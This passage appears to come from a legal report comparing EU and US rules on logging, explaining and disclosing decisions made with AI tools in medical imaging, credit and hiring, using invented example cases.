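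A refused borrower could reasonably answer that Annex III lists credit scoring regardless of when Article 6 starts to apply, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 when they rewrote Article 113 in July 2026. The exemption for older systems is a bigger obstacle. Under Article 111(2), the whole Regulation, apart from its prohibitions, applies to the "operators" of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the postponed rules start to apply. Operators include deployers, and every credit-scoring system in use today was on the market before December 2027, so a lender could owe no explanation under Article 86 even if that article is in force.

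The gap Mahale identifies is therefore probably theoretical. For most new systems, the right to an explanation and the logging duty will in effect start together in December 2027, and for most older systems perhaps neither will ever apply. By the same reasoning, companies and others may not yet have to report incidents under Article 73, which is also in Chapter IX. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not settled the question.

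Even when a decision falls under Article 86, any other EU law that provides the same right takes precedence. A borrower refused credit by a fully automated system should therefore look first to the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which already gives the borrower a right to a more useful explanation.

### What people can obtain under the GDPR

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If it made a significant decision about them solely by automated means, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has a month to answer.

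The Court of Justice explained what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found the customer not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, resisted explaining it in detail, citing trade secrecy.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that the application would have succeeded with €3,000 less debt.

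Because of the words "actually applied", a general account of how credit scores work is not enough if it doesn't match what happened in the case. To calculate accurately how a smaller debt would have affected the result, the lender has to rerun the model, which requires the original input, the model version and the threshold. The GDPR doesn't list these as fields to log, but a lender that has lost them may be unable to give the required explanation.

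A company cannot refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The ruling also bars countries from adopting laws that normally exclude access when trade secrets are involved.

The right to an explanation is less useful for the head CT, because a radiologist made the decision. Human involvement does not always rule out the right, however. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The same reasoning might apply to a clinic that routinely adopted an AI's "normal" results, but a radiologist who dismissed the AI's flag could hardly have relied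 on it.

But the ordinary right to a copy of one's data could help our patient considerably. The flag, its location and the score of 0.63 are information about an identifiable person. In *FT v DW* (2023), a dental patient wanted their records for a claim against the dentist. The Court held that patients are entitled to a free first copy and need not give a reason. A patient in the EU could therefore ask for every AI result about the scan before deciding whether to sue, while a New York patient may first have to persuade a judge that the chart is incomplete.

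Access to the display log is more limited. *Pankki S*, another 2023 ruling, concerned a Finnish bank's log of which employees had looked at a customer's data. The Court held that the customer could learn when and why they had looked, but normally not their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Our patient already knows the radiologist's name from the signed report, so learning when someone opened the marked image could be enough. However, the GDPR covers only data an organisation still holds, and it doesn't require the hospital to have logged the display.

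### The Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, people injured by defective products can claim compensation whether or not the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI that runs on the provider's own servers. A European patient would therefore not face the argument, common in US courts, that software is too intangible to count as a product.

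The patient still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A disclosure order can help with this, but it must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the provider to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate. A provider with millions of lines of server logs might then have to extract the entries for one scan and explain the codes in them. A provider that shows it needs evidence to defend itself can also obtain it from the patient.

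The court must presume a defect if the provider withholds evidence, or if the patient shows either that an obvious malfunction caused the damage or that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Under one of the directive's recitals, products that break such a rule include those without the means of logging that the law requires. A provider that ignored Article 12 could therefore face a presumption of defect in a lawsuit as well as a regulator's fine.

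The vagueness of Article 12 weakens this incentive. A patient could easily show that a tool with no logging broke the law. It would be much harder to show this for a tool that logged its errors but not what appeared on the screen, especially if the provider had followed an official standard with the same omission. The final wording of two technical standards may therefore affect who wins some injury claims.

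None of this applies to the scan in the invented entry, which was taken in March 2026. Suppose the same events happen in a German hospital in January 2029, with a tool new enough for the directive to cover. If the complete entry survives, the timely warning it records puts the provider in a strong position, as it would in a US court. The patient could still argue that the tool raised so many false alarms, or displayed its warnings so poorly, that a reasonable radiologist would stop heeding them. To support that claim, the patient could ask the court to order the provider to disclose its tests of the display and the tool's error rates for calcifications.

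Suppose that nobody logged the display and the radiologist says no warning appeared. The patient has a plausible claim that the software failed, and the court orders the provider to produce its server log. If the provider has the log but withholds it, the court presumes a defect. If the harm is typical of such a defect, as brain damage after a missing bleed warning plausibly is, the court can also presume that the defect caused it. The provider can rebut either presumption, for example by proving that the hospital's worklist software discarded the warning or that treatment that night would not have helped.

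If the warning failed to appear and the radiologist also read the scan carelessly, the provider cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the radiologist's mistake. National law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital or the radiologist, and then the record of who saw what would matter again.

The disclosure rule covers only the defendant in a product claim, usually the provider. Claims against the hospital or radiologist depend on national malpractice law and rules of evidence. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence too, but withdrew it in 2025. The hospital holds most of the viewing and reporting logs that show what the radiologist saw and did, so a patient who needs them has to rely on the GDPR or on whatever disclosure the national court allows.

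## What the FDA and US health-record rules require

US federal law has no counterpart to Article 12 of the AI Act. The FDA regulates medical devices, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that holds patients' charts. HIPAA, the health privacy law, sets security rules that hospitals and their vendors must follow. Which of these rules apply to an AI tool depends first on whether the law treats the tool as a medical device.

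### Which software counts as a device

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the exemption, and replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor.
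- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, in the wording that Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces, so that its maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

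The head-CT tool is a device because it analyses an image, which the first condition rules out, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It would still be a device however clearly it explained each flag.

Suppose the hospital also uses a text-based adviser that reads a patient's chart and suggests a treatment. For a patient with kidney disease, it might recommend a blood-pressure drug and show the doctor the laboratory results and guideline passage that support the choice. This adviser is probably exempt, because the doctor can compare the passage with the results. If it gave only the drug's name, it would fail the fourth condition and count as a device.

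The exemption has widened in practice. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list of options was normally a device. The FDA will now ease enforcement for some of this software, mainly on the condition that only one option is clinically appropriate, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could resume full enforcement without asking Congress.

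Software can lose the exemption if it is used for urgent decisions, because a doctor with minutes to act has little chance to review the basis of a recommendation. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* includes time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight. If the adviser recommended a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke in the emergency department, it would probably be a device.

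It is less clear how the fourth condition applies to a language model. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the revised guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, even though the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its recommendation, but the statute arguably doesn't require it to, because the doctor can still check the drug against the clinical guideline.

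The fourth condition also does not require any records. It concerns what the software makes possible and what its maker intends, so an adviser could show the guideline passage, store nothing, and still be exempt. Its maker would then not have to keep a complaint file or report injuries to the FDA. If the adviser recommended the wrong drug and a doctor prescribed it, federal device law would not require anyone to record what the adviser had recommended.

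### What the FDA asks for when software is a device

The FDA collects most of its information before a tool goes on sale. Its classification rule for software that flags urgent scans requires a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs and limitations. The manufacturer must test how accurate the tool is and whether it speeds up the reading of urgent cases. The labelling must identify the intended patients and users, warn of situations where the tool may fail, and summarise the test results with their statistical uncertainty.

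That rule covers only tools that don't mark a location on the image. The tool in the invented entry does, so it would probably fall under a related rule for detection software, which also requires proof that radiologists perform better with the tool than without it. The patient's lawyer could learn from the documents required under either rule how the tool performed in testing, but neither rule requires the tool to store each flag.

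The FDA normally has to review a significant change to a device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get certain changes approved in advance and then make them without a new marketing submission (Fox, *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. The current guidance on these plans dates from 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*).

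If the head-CT tool has such a plan, release 4.2.2 could handle calcifications differently from release 4.2.1 without a new FDA review. That gives the hospital even more reason to store the version number with each flag, but the plan doesn't require the provider to send it.

After selling a device, the vendor must handle complaints about it and keep a file of them. A radiologist who phones the vendor to say that the tool keeps flagging calcifications has made a complaint. If the vendor investigates, its file should identify the device and the person complaining, and give the date, the problem and any corrective action. In the head-CT case, such a file could prove that the vendor knew about these false alarms before the scan. But the file contains only what people report, and few radiologists would report every false flag.

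The provider must also report to the FDA, generally within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. A hospital has ten working days to report serious injuries to the manufacturer, and deaths to both the manufacturer and the FDA. A device can contribute through a malfunction, poor design, poor labelling or user error.

Permanent brain damage counts as a serious injury under FDA reporting rules. As in the EU, the duty to report the missed bleed may depend on whether the warning reached the screen, but the FDA doesn't require anyone to log that.

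The FDA set out more detailed expectations for AI in draft guidance on 7 January 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists its main subjects as device descriptions, validation, risk management and clear labelling, covering a product's whole life from design to monitoring after sale. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, developers are increasingly expected to monitor for drift, a loss of accuracy that can occur when patients or scanners change.

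The document is still a draft. The FDA's device centre has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, for documents it will publish if resources permit. Even the final version would not bind manufacturers. The FDA has also reduced its guidance elsewhere. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Even if providers did monitor for drift, they wouldn't necessarily produce records of individual decisions, because they can test the system on a sample of scans whose correct answers they know and keep only the error rates.

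The FDA requires event records for some devices. Its rule for software that automatically controls insulin pumps requires a stored record of the commands the software issues, its malfunctions, and alarms with users' acknowledgements. The record must be kept long enough for someone to audit communications between the connected devices. These fields resemble the output, display and response rows of the head-CT entry.

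The rules for radiology software contain no similar requirement, although the radiologist's response is the main safeguard against a wrong flag. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends logging security events, such as attempted break-ins. The FDA therefore does not generally require devices to log each recommendation, but the insulin rule shows that it could require this of a particular type of device.

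### Why Part 11 rarely applies

Software vendors often advertise their audit logs as compliant with 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records and signatures. The FDA does not require such a log for AI recommendations, and a compliant log does not necessarily contain enough information to reconstruct a recommendation.

Part 11 applies to electronic records that a company submits to the FDA or that another FDA rule requires it to keep, such as a drug maker's production records or a device maker's complaint files. Systems that hold these records must have a secure, time-stamped audit trail showing when someone created, changed or deleted a record, and changes must not obscure the earlier version.

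No FDA rule requires a hospital to record how a radiologist responded to a flag in ordinary care, so Part 11 doesn't apply to entry 4417, but it does apply to the vendor's electronic complaint file. If an employee deleted a sentence about calcifications from that file, the audit trail should show the deletion. Part 11 can also apply to data from a clinical trial of the tool, although the FDA has said it does not intend to assess hospitals' health-record systems for compliance with it, even when a trial uses their data.

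Where Part 11 applies, its audit trail requirement covers the history of a record but not what the record must contain. A vendor could track every change to a log that never included the score, the threshold or the display. A hospital that sees "Part 11 compliant" in a brochure still has to ask which fields the log contains.

### HIPAA logs and certified software

HIPAA's audit-control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), does produce records of individual events. Hospitals, and vendors that handle patient data for them, must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing or using electronic health data. The standard doesn't list which fields to log, so each organisation decides how much detail to record based on its own risks. Most want the logs to help them catch people who open charts without a good reason.

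In the head-CT case, a HIPAA log would probably show that someone using account R-118 opened the scan at 02:21. HIPAA doesn't require the log to show that a warning was on the screen or how long the marked image stayed open. The tool also uses patient data, so its analysis of the scan is arguably "activity" too. Even then, a hospital could comply by logging that the AI server opened the scan, without storing what the tool found.

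ONC's certification rules are more specific. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Certified products must log who did what to which patient's data and when, protect the log against changes, and let staff produce reports from it. ONC (2024) ties these audit criteria to a standard for synchronised clocks.

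In December 2024, ONC added privacy and security requirements for algorithm-based decision support, which it said it had left out by mistake (Healthcare IT News, *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*). However, certification mainly covers the software that holds the chart. Radiologists usually view scans in a separate, uncertified product, so these rules may not produce a log showing that the marked image was open.

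The nearest federal equivalent to the human-response row is a feedback requirement. Under the text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software must let users give electronic feedback on certain decision-support advice and must be able to export that feedback. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the fields as the intervention, the action taken, the user's feedback, the user, the date and the location. If a doctor dismissed a guideline reminder with the comment "already discussed", the hospital could export the comment with the doctor's name and the date.

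The requirement doesn't cover most AI, though. It applies to "evidence-based" interventions, which typically follow rules that people have written from clinical guidelines. It excludes software that learns relationships from training data, which ONC classes as "predictive". It also excludes evidence-based advice that uses none of the types of patient data on ONC's list, according to ONC's (2024) guide to the criterion. Systems may therefore keep better records of dismissed simple reminders than of dismissed neural network warnings, even though the warnings are much harder to reconstruct.

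The exported fields also omit the patient, the input and the software version. A hospital would have to match the feedback to the chart by user and date, which could be difficult if a doctor dismissed the same reminder for several patients that day. The criterion requires the software to offer the function, but it doesn't require doctors to enter a reason, let alone a useful one.

### What deregulation has removed

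ONC's deregulatory rule, HTI-5, became final in October 2026. The GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* lists the rule's main effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few changes taking effect on 1 January 2027. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

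| Certification rule | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security criteria, including audit logs | Remove all 13 | Keep |
| Information about how predictive tools work and perform | Remove | Remove |
| Risk management for predictive tools | Remove | Remove |
| Exportable feedback on evidence-based advice | Keep, with a new paragraph number | Presumably kept |

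ONC kept the audit-log criteria after most commenters opposed removing them. According to Gayed's investor newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026), small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into contracts. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* had noted that other laws, contracts or customers might still require functions that ONC no longer certified. Without the criteria, HIPAA would still have required some kind of log, but it doesn't specify the fields, so hospitals might have had to negotiate for details that certified software now has to include.

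The rule removes most of the information that ONC required about AI. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor their models for drift.

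Removing the attributes doesn't change the record of an individual decision, but it makes a dismissed sepsis warning harder to judge. Hospitals that didn't save the attributes may have to ask the developer for the tool's error rates, and the developer could refuse.

ONC argued in its proposal in the Federal Register (2025) that the attributes weren't producing the expected benefits. It had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It had since found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened the attributes. Doctors probably did ignore them during care, but the lack of public evidence is a weak argument because the attributes had been available for less than a year and hospitals rarely publish who reads their software's documentation. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters also objected that the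 main readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety.

The change matters more for a text-based adviser that a developer supplies as part of its chart software than for the head-CT tool, which still needs FDA labelling with its test results. If the adviser is exempt from device regulation, it never needed FDA labelling, and it now loses the source attributes too. Nonalgorithmic argues that for many such tools, only the federal nondiscrimination rule remains. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination by decision-support tools, but it doesn't require a log of each recommendation.

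Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 attributes into their contracts and to record overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took. In its example, from Medicare's trial of AI-assisted treatment approval in Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved, a rate that can't be calculated from the final decisions alone.

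HTI-5 does not change HIPAA's audit-control standard, because that standard is not part of ONC's certification programme. Another new HIPAA rule may help patients obtain records without suing. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that it gives hospitals 15 days to answer a patient's request, down from 30. The right of access covers records that a hospital uses to make decisions about a patient. Our patient could argue that this includes the flag, since the radiologist considered it before signing the report. The right probably doesn't cover the log of who opened the scan, so the patient would still need discovery to obtain it.

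## What US states and credit law require

Since the 1970s, credit law has required lenders to explain a decision to the person it harmed. None of the federal health rules requires this, but Colorado has now borrowed from credit law for other decisions that involve AI. Other states instead require a human reviewer, preserved data, or only disclosure that a clinician or employer used AI.

| Law | Main duty for a single decision | Who bears it | In force | Who can enforce it |
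|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Lenders | Since the 1970s | Federal agencies; applicants can sue |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice after an adverse decision, correction of data, human review | Deployers | 1 January 2027, with enforcement suspended | Attorney general only |
| California privacy rules | Notice beforehand, access to the output, opt-out or appeal | Larger businesses | 1 January 2027 | Privacy agency and attorney general |
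| California employment rules | Preserved decision data | Employers with five or more employees | 1 October 2025 | Civil Rights Department; individuals can sue |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Notice that the employer uses AI | Employers | 1 January 2026 | Department of Human Rights; individuals can sue |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician decides on medical necessity | Health insurers | 1 January 2025 | Insurance and managed-care regulators |
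| Texas SB 815 | No automated refusal of treatment | Insurers' reviewers | 1 September 2025 | Insurance commissioner |
| Texas SB 1188 | Review of AI-made records, disclosure to the patient | Clinicians | 1 September 2025 | Attorney general and licensing bodies |
| Illinois HB 1806 | A therapist approves any AI treatment plan | Licensed therapists | August 2025 | Professional licensing department |

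### Reasons for a refused loan

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of the applicant completing the application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Under the regulation's express terms, it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or that the applicant's score was too low.

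The reasons a lender gives must also be true. The regulation's official commentary requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*), so the lender needs a record of those factors.

Suppose a Colorado resident applies to a bank for a $15,000 personal loan in March 2027. The bank's model awards points for four factors and recommends refusal if the total is below 620. The applicant scores 572, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. The bank stores the following fields, whose values are all invented for this example.

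| Stored field | Invented value | Use in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 8 March 2027, loan refused | States the outcome and starts Colorado's 30-day deadline |
| Input | Income $4,000 a month; debt payments $2,120; seven months in current job | Supplies the facts behind the reasons |
| Credit report | Agency's name, the applicant's credit score and its date | Supplies details that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires |
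| Model and version | LoanPoints 3.4 and its developer | Answers a request under Colorado law |
| Output | 572 points; threshold 620 | Confirms that the model recommended refusal |
| Points for each factor | See the next table | Yields the principal reasons |
| Human response | Officer confirms, adding no reason | Describes the roles of the model and the officer |

The total score and the threshold show that the applicant failed but not why. Under the commentary to Regulation B, the bank may find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the threshold. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

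| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the threshold | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 90 | 128 | 38 |
| Time in current job | 70 | 95 | 25 |
| Card balances as a share of limits | 150 | 148 | None |
| Past repayments | 262 | 255 | None |
| Total | 572 | 626 | 54 |

The notice should therefore say that the applicant's debt payments are too high for their income and that they have not been in their job long enough. Someone who had only the applicant's points might put the job first, because its score of 70 is the lowest in the column. So the bank has to keep the averages for version 3.4 as well as the applicant's entry.

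If the applicant had scored 640 and the officer had refused the loan anyway, the reasons would have to come from the officer's assessment, because the applicant would have passed the model's. If the entry had only "override" and an empty reason field, the bank would have no truthful reason to put in the notice.

If the bank writes only that the applicant "did not meet our lending criteria", the notice alone shows that the bank violated Regulation B. The applicant can sue within five years for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A specific but false reason is harder to catch. If an employee ticks "limited credit history" on a standard form, the notice looks proper, and only the stored list of factors shows that the model never scored the length of anyone's credit history.

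This arithmetic is easy because the model adds up points. A neural network doesn't, so the bank has to rely on a method such as SHAP or LIME, and these can give different reasons for the same decision. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the comparison above, but that is hard to show for a model with no points to compare. A bank that chooses its method in advance and stores the result with each decision can at least show that it didn't pick the more convenient explanation after a complaint.

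In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer-finance regulator, said that a lender cannot excuse a missing reason by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In another, in September 2023, it warned lenders against ticking a reason on the sample form unless it accurately reflected what they relied on. The Bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. According to Guda and colleagues, the requirement to give reasons is in Regulation B, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. The withdrawal may well mean fewer investigations, but it gives a lender no defence in court.

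US bank supervisors revised their model-risk guidance in April 2026 but excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new. Guda and colleagues used AI agents to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. Ordinary agent software did not produce a record of each decision that could support an adverse-action notice, so they had to build one. Their internal audits found tool logs that nobody could match to a case, and an outdated policy that had made the agents demand unnecessary checks from customers. To trace a reason across agents, they had to record the messages between them as well as each model's output. Their account covers one company's deployment, but a lender whose agents pass documents to one another will probably face the same problem.

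### Colorado extends the notice beyond credit

Colorado passed a broader AI law in May 2024 that would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler recounts, and then replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* before it took effect. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026. The new law covers decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

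The new law applies when an AI output plays more than a trivial part in a decision and affects the outcome. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the AI played. It must also tell the person how to find out the sources of the personal data and the tool's name, version and developer. It must also explain how to have wrong data corrected and how to have a human review the decision.

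Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. A first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out in August and borrows heavily from credit law. It requires specific principal reasons and rejects "internal standards or policies" as an explanation, as Regulation B does. In one example, a landlord who charges double the usual deposit because of a risk score must disclose the score, 82 out of 100, and the rental history and credit score behind it.

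Under the same draft, a deployer breaks the law if it can't accurately explain why the AI influenced the decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) concludes that employers could not use a hiring tool in Colorado unless its vendor could supply the reasons behind each output. That would give small employers the bargaining power that small clinics lack, because every vendor that wanted Colorado customers would have to provide this information. The statute already requires developers to give deployers the information they reasonably need for the notice, although developers may withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so.

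The department revised the draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections. The revision would still make deployers name every source of personal data, including the original source when a data broker only passed the information on. It would also treat a final score as personal data that people can ask to see. The Chamber argues that applicants could use disclosed scores to work out how a fraud model operates. This worry is reasonable for fraud detection but weaker for an ordinary loan or job application, where a single score reveals little about the model. The Chamber would prefer companies to name only categories of sources, but a refused applicant who learned that the data came from "public records" would not know which court or agency to ask for a correction.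 The privacy group EPIC and two allied organisations asked for stronger rules in the same round of comments.

Our bank can send a single notice if its federal notice also covers what Colorado requires. The bank would add a statement that it used an automated model, a link to the model's details and data sources, and an explanation of the applicant's rights. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, has asked Colorado to align its notice requirements more closely with federal law.

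Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the refused applicant cannot sue under the Act. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company normally gets 60 days to do so, but this protection expires in 2030 and does not cover knowing or repeated violations. The Act covers most large employers, landlords and lenders in the state, but the legislature funded its first year with only $46,190, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

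For now, the attorney general can't enforce the Act. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked that law's enforcement on 27 April. According to LawFuel, the order also covers the replacement. xAI must request an injunction within 28 days of the final rules, and the order lasts until 14 days after the court decides that request. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described enforcement as suspended on 8 October, so it is unlikely to begin on 1 January. But the Act covers decisions made from that date. If xAI loses, a company that stored no records while waiting for the court may be unable to explain the decisions it made in the meantime.

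### A human reviewer or an appeal

Colorado gives people an opportunity for human review of an adverse decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the Act's definition, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, not default to the AI's output, and have enough information to understand the main factors behind it. A record of the review should therefore show which documents the reviewer opened and what they concluded. Crenshaw writes that the statute requires only the training and the authority to override, which leaves out the other three conditions.

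California's privacy rules apply only if a business makes a significant decision without human involvement, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this standard, the business must let people opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards. Some hiring and admission tools are exempt from this requirement if they only assess a person's ability to perform and they work without unlawful discrimination.

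People covered by the California rules can also find out how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. This goes further than Illinois HB 3773, which requires employers to disclose that they use AI but not to explain any particular rejection. The Illinois notice requirement covers AI in recruitment and hiring but expressly mentions employees, so whether rejected outside applicants get any notice may depend on the state's rules.

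Human review can have opposite effects in the two states with new rules. In California, genuine review takes a decision outside the rules. Colorado's October draft presumes that the AI influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the outcome matched it. A company can rebut this presumption, for example with evidence made at the time showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The Chamber complains that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree.

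A company could rebut the presumption with a first opinion like those the German mammogram readers recorded, so the complaint is correct but incomplete. An employer in both states could use the same entry to show human involvement in California and to rebut the presumption in Colorado. Many employers will find this too slow for a first pass through thousands of job applications and will have to give the notices instead.

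### Data that employers must preserve

California's employment rules require employers to keep "automated-decision system data", which broadly means a system's input data and results. If screening software rejects a job applicant, the employer should still have the application, the score or ranking, and the outcome four years later. The employer must also keep its selection criteria, which arguably include the score below which the software rejected people. The rules don't clearly require the employer to record who looked at the result or which version of the model produced it, so the employer may be unable to reproduce the result.

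These rules are part of California's employment discrimination law, so a rejected applicant can complain to the Civil Rights Department and then sue. If the applicant suspects that the software marks down older people, the preserved results of other applicants could be much better evidence than a statement of reasons, because a plausible reason for one rejection can't reveal a pattern.

Colorado's record-keeping duty is looser. Deployers must keep whatever is "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance, and the statute's examples are version identifiers, lists of changes, and documents about measures to reduce risk. A company could keep all of these without keeping any individual's input or score, but it would then struggle to prove that its notice to that person was accurate. The duty to explain decisions is therefore likely to affect what companies record more than the record-keeping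 duty does.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which took effect in 2020, can instead require deletion. If an employer uses AI to analyse a video interview, the applicant can ask for the recording to be deleted, and the employer has 30 days to comply. A rejected applicant who asks for privacy reasons may destroy the main input to the decision before thinking of challenging it. The employer would do well to mention this risk when it confirms the request, and to keep the score and its reasons separately where the law allows.

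Texas's general AI statute, HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does not require a record of each decision. It prohibits using AI with intent to discriminate, and only the attorney general can enforce it. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's data, outputs and monitoring. Like New York City's hiring-audit law, this requirement covers the system as a whole, so a company could answer fully without being able to explain what happened to the person who complained. Intent is also hard to prove from a decision record, which shows what a model did but seldom why a company chose to use it.

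### Clinicians and insurers

Colorado has the broadest of the new state notice laws, but it offers the patient in the head-CT case almost nothing. The law exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees. It also exempts hospitals covered by HIPAA from its main duties, except for employment decisions. The hospital only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but it owes a more detailed explanation if AI helps decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance.

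A Texas patient would have a better chance of learning about the tool. Under SB 1188, clinicians may use AI for diagnosis if they review all records created with it, and they must tell patients that they use it. HB 149 also requires providers to disclose AI use in health care, though in an emergency they can do so afterward. That requirement is in a section about government agencies, so it is unclear whether it covers private hospitals. Neither statute requires the hospital to reveal that the tool flagged this particular scan, but a patient who knows about the tool can ask for its result.

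The Texas duty to review AI-made records could also affect the radiologist. If the software drafted the report and the radiologist signed it without checking, the signature would hide a breach of the statute. In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), Dan Silverboard, a health-care lawyer at Holland & Knight, recommends that physicians record whether they used AI, whether they followed its recommendation, and why. His advice is meant to reduce risk, and the Texas statute does not list these fields. But a chart that followed it would contain the most important parts of the human response in the head-CT entry, and the patient's lawyer would look there first.

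Illinois's HB 1806 prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently and requires them to review and approve any treatment plan it generates. California's AB 3030 requires clinics to label messages about a patient's clinical condition as AI-generated if generative AI wrote them, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. A clinic that leaves off the label therefore needs some evidence of the review, such as the reviewer's name and the time, to show later that the exemption applied.

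California's SB 1120 places stricter duties on insurers. An AI tool may not refuse, delay or change care on the ground that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue can make that decision. If an insurer's software recommends refusing a follow-up brain scan, for example, the recommendation must take into account the patient's own history and circumstances and may not be based solely on data about a group of patients. If the reviewing physician agrees, the insurer must explain the clinical reasons, and its letter to the treating doctor must name the professional responsible.

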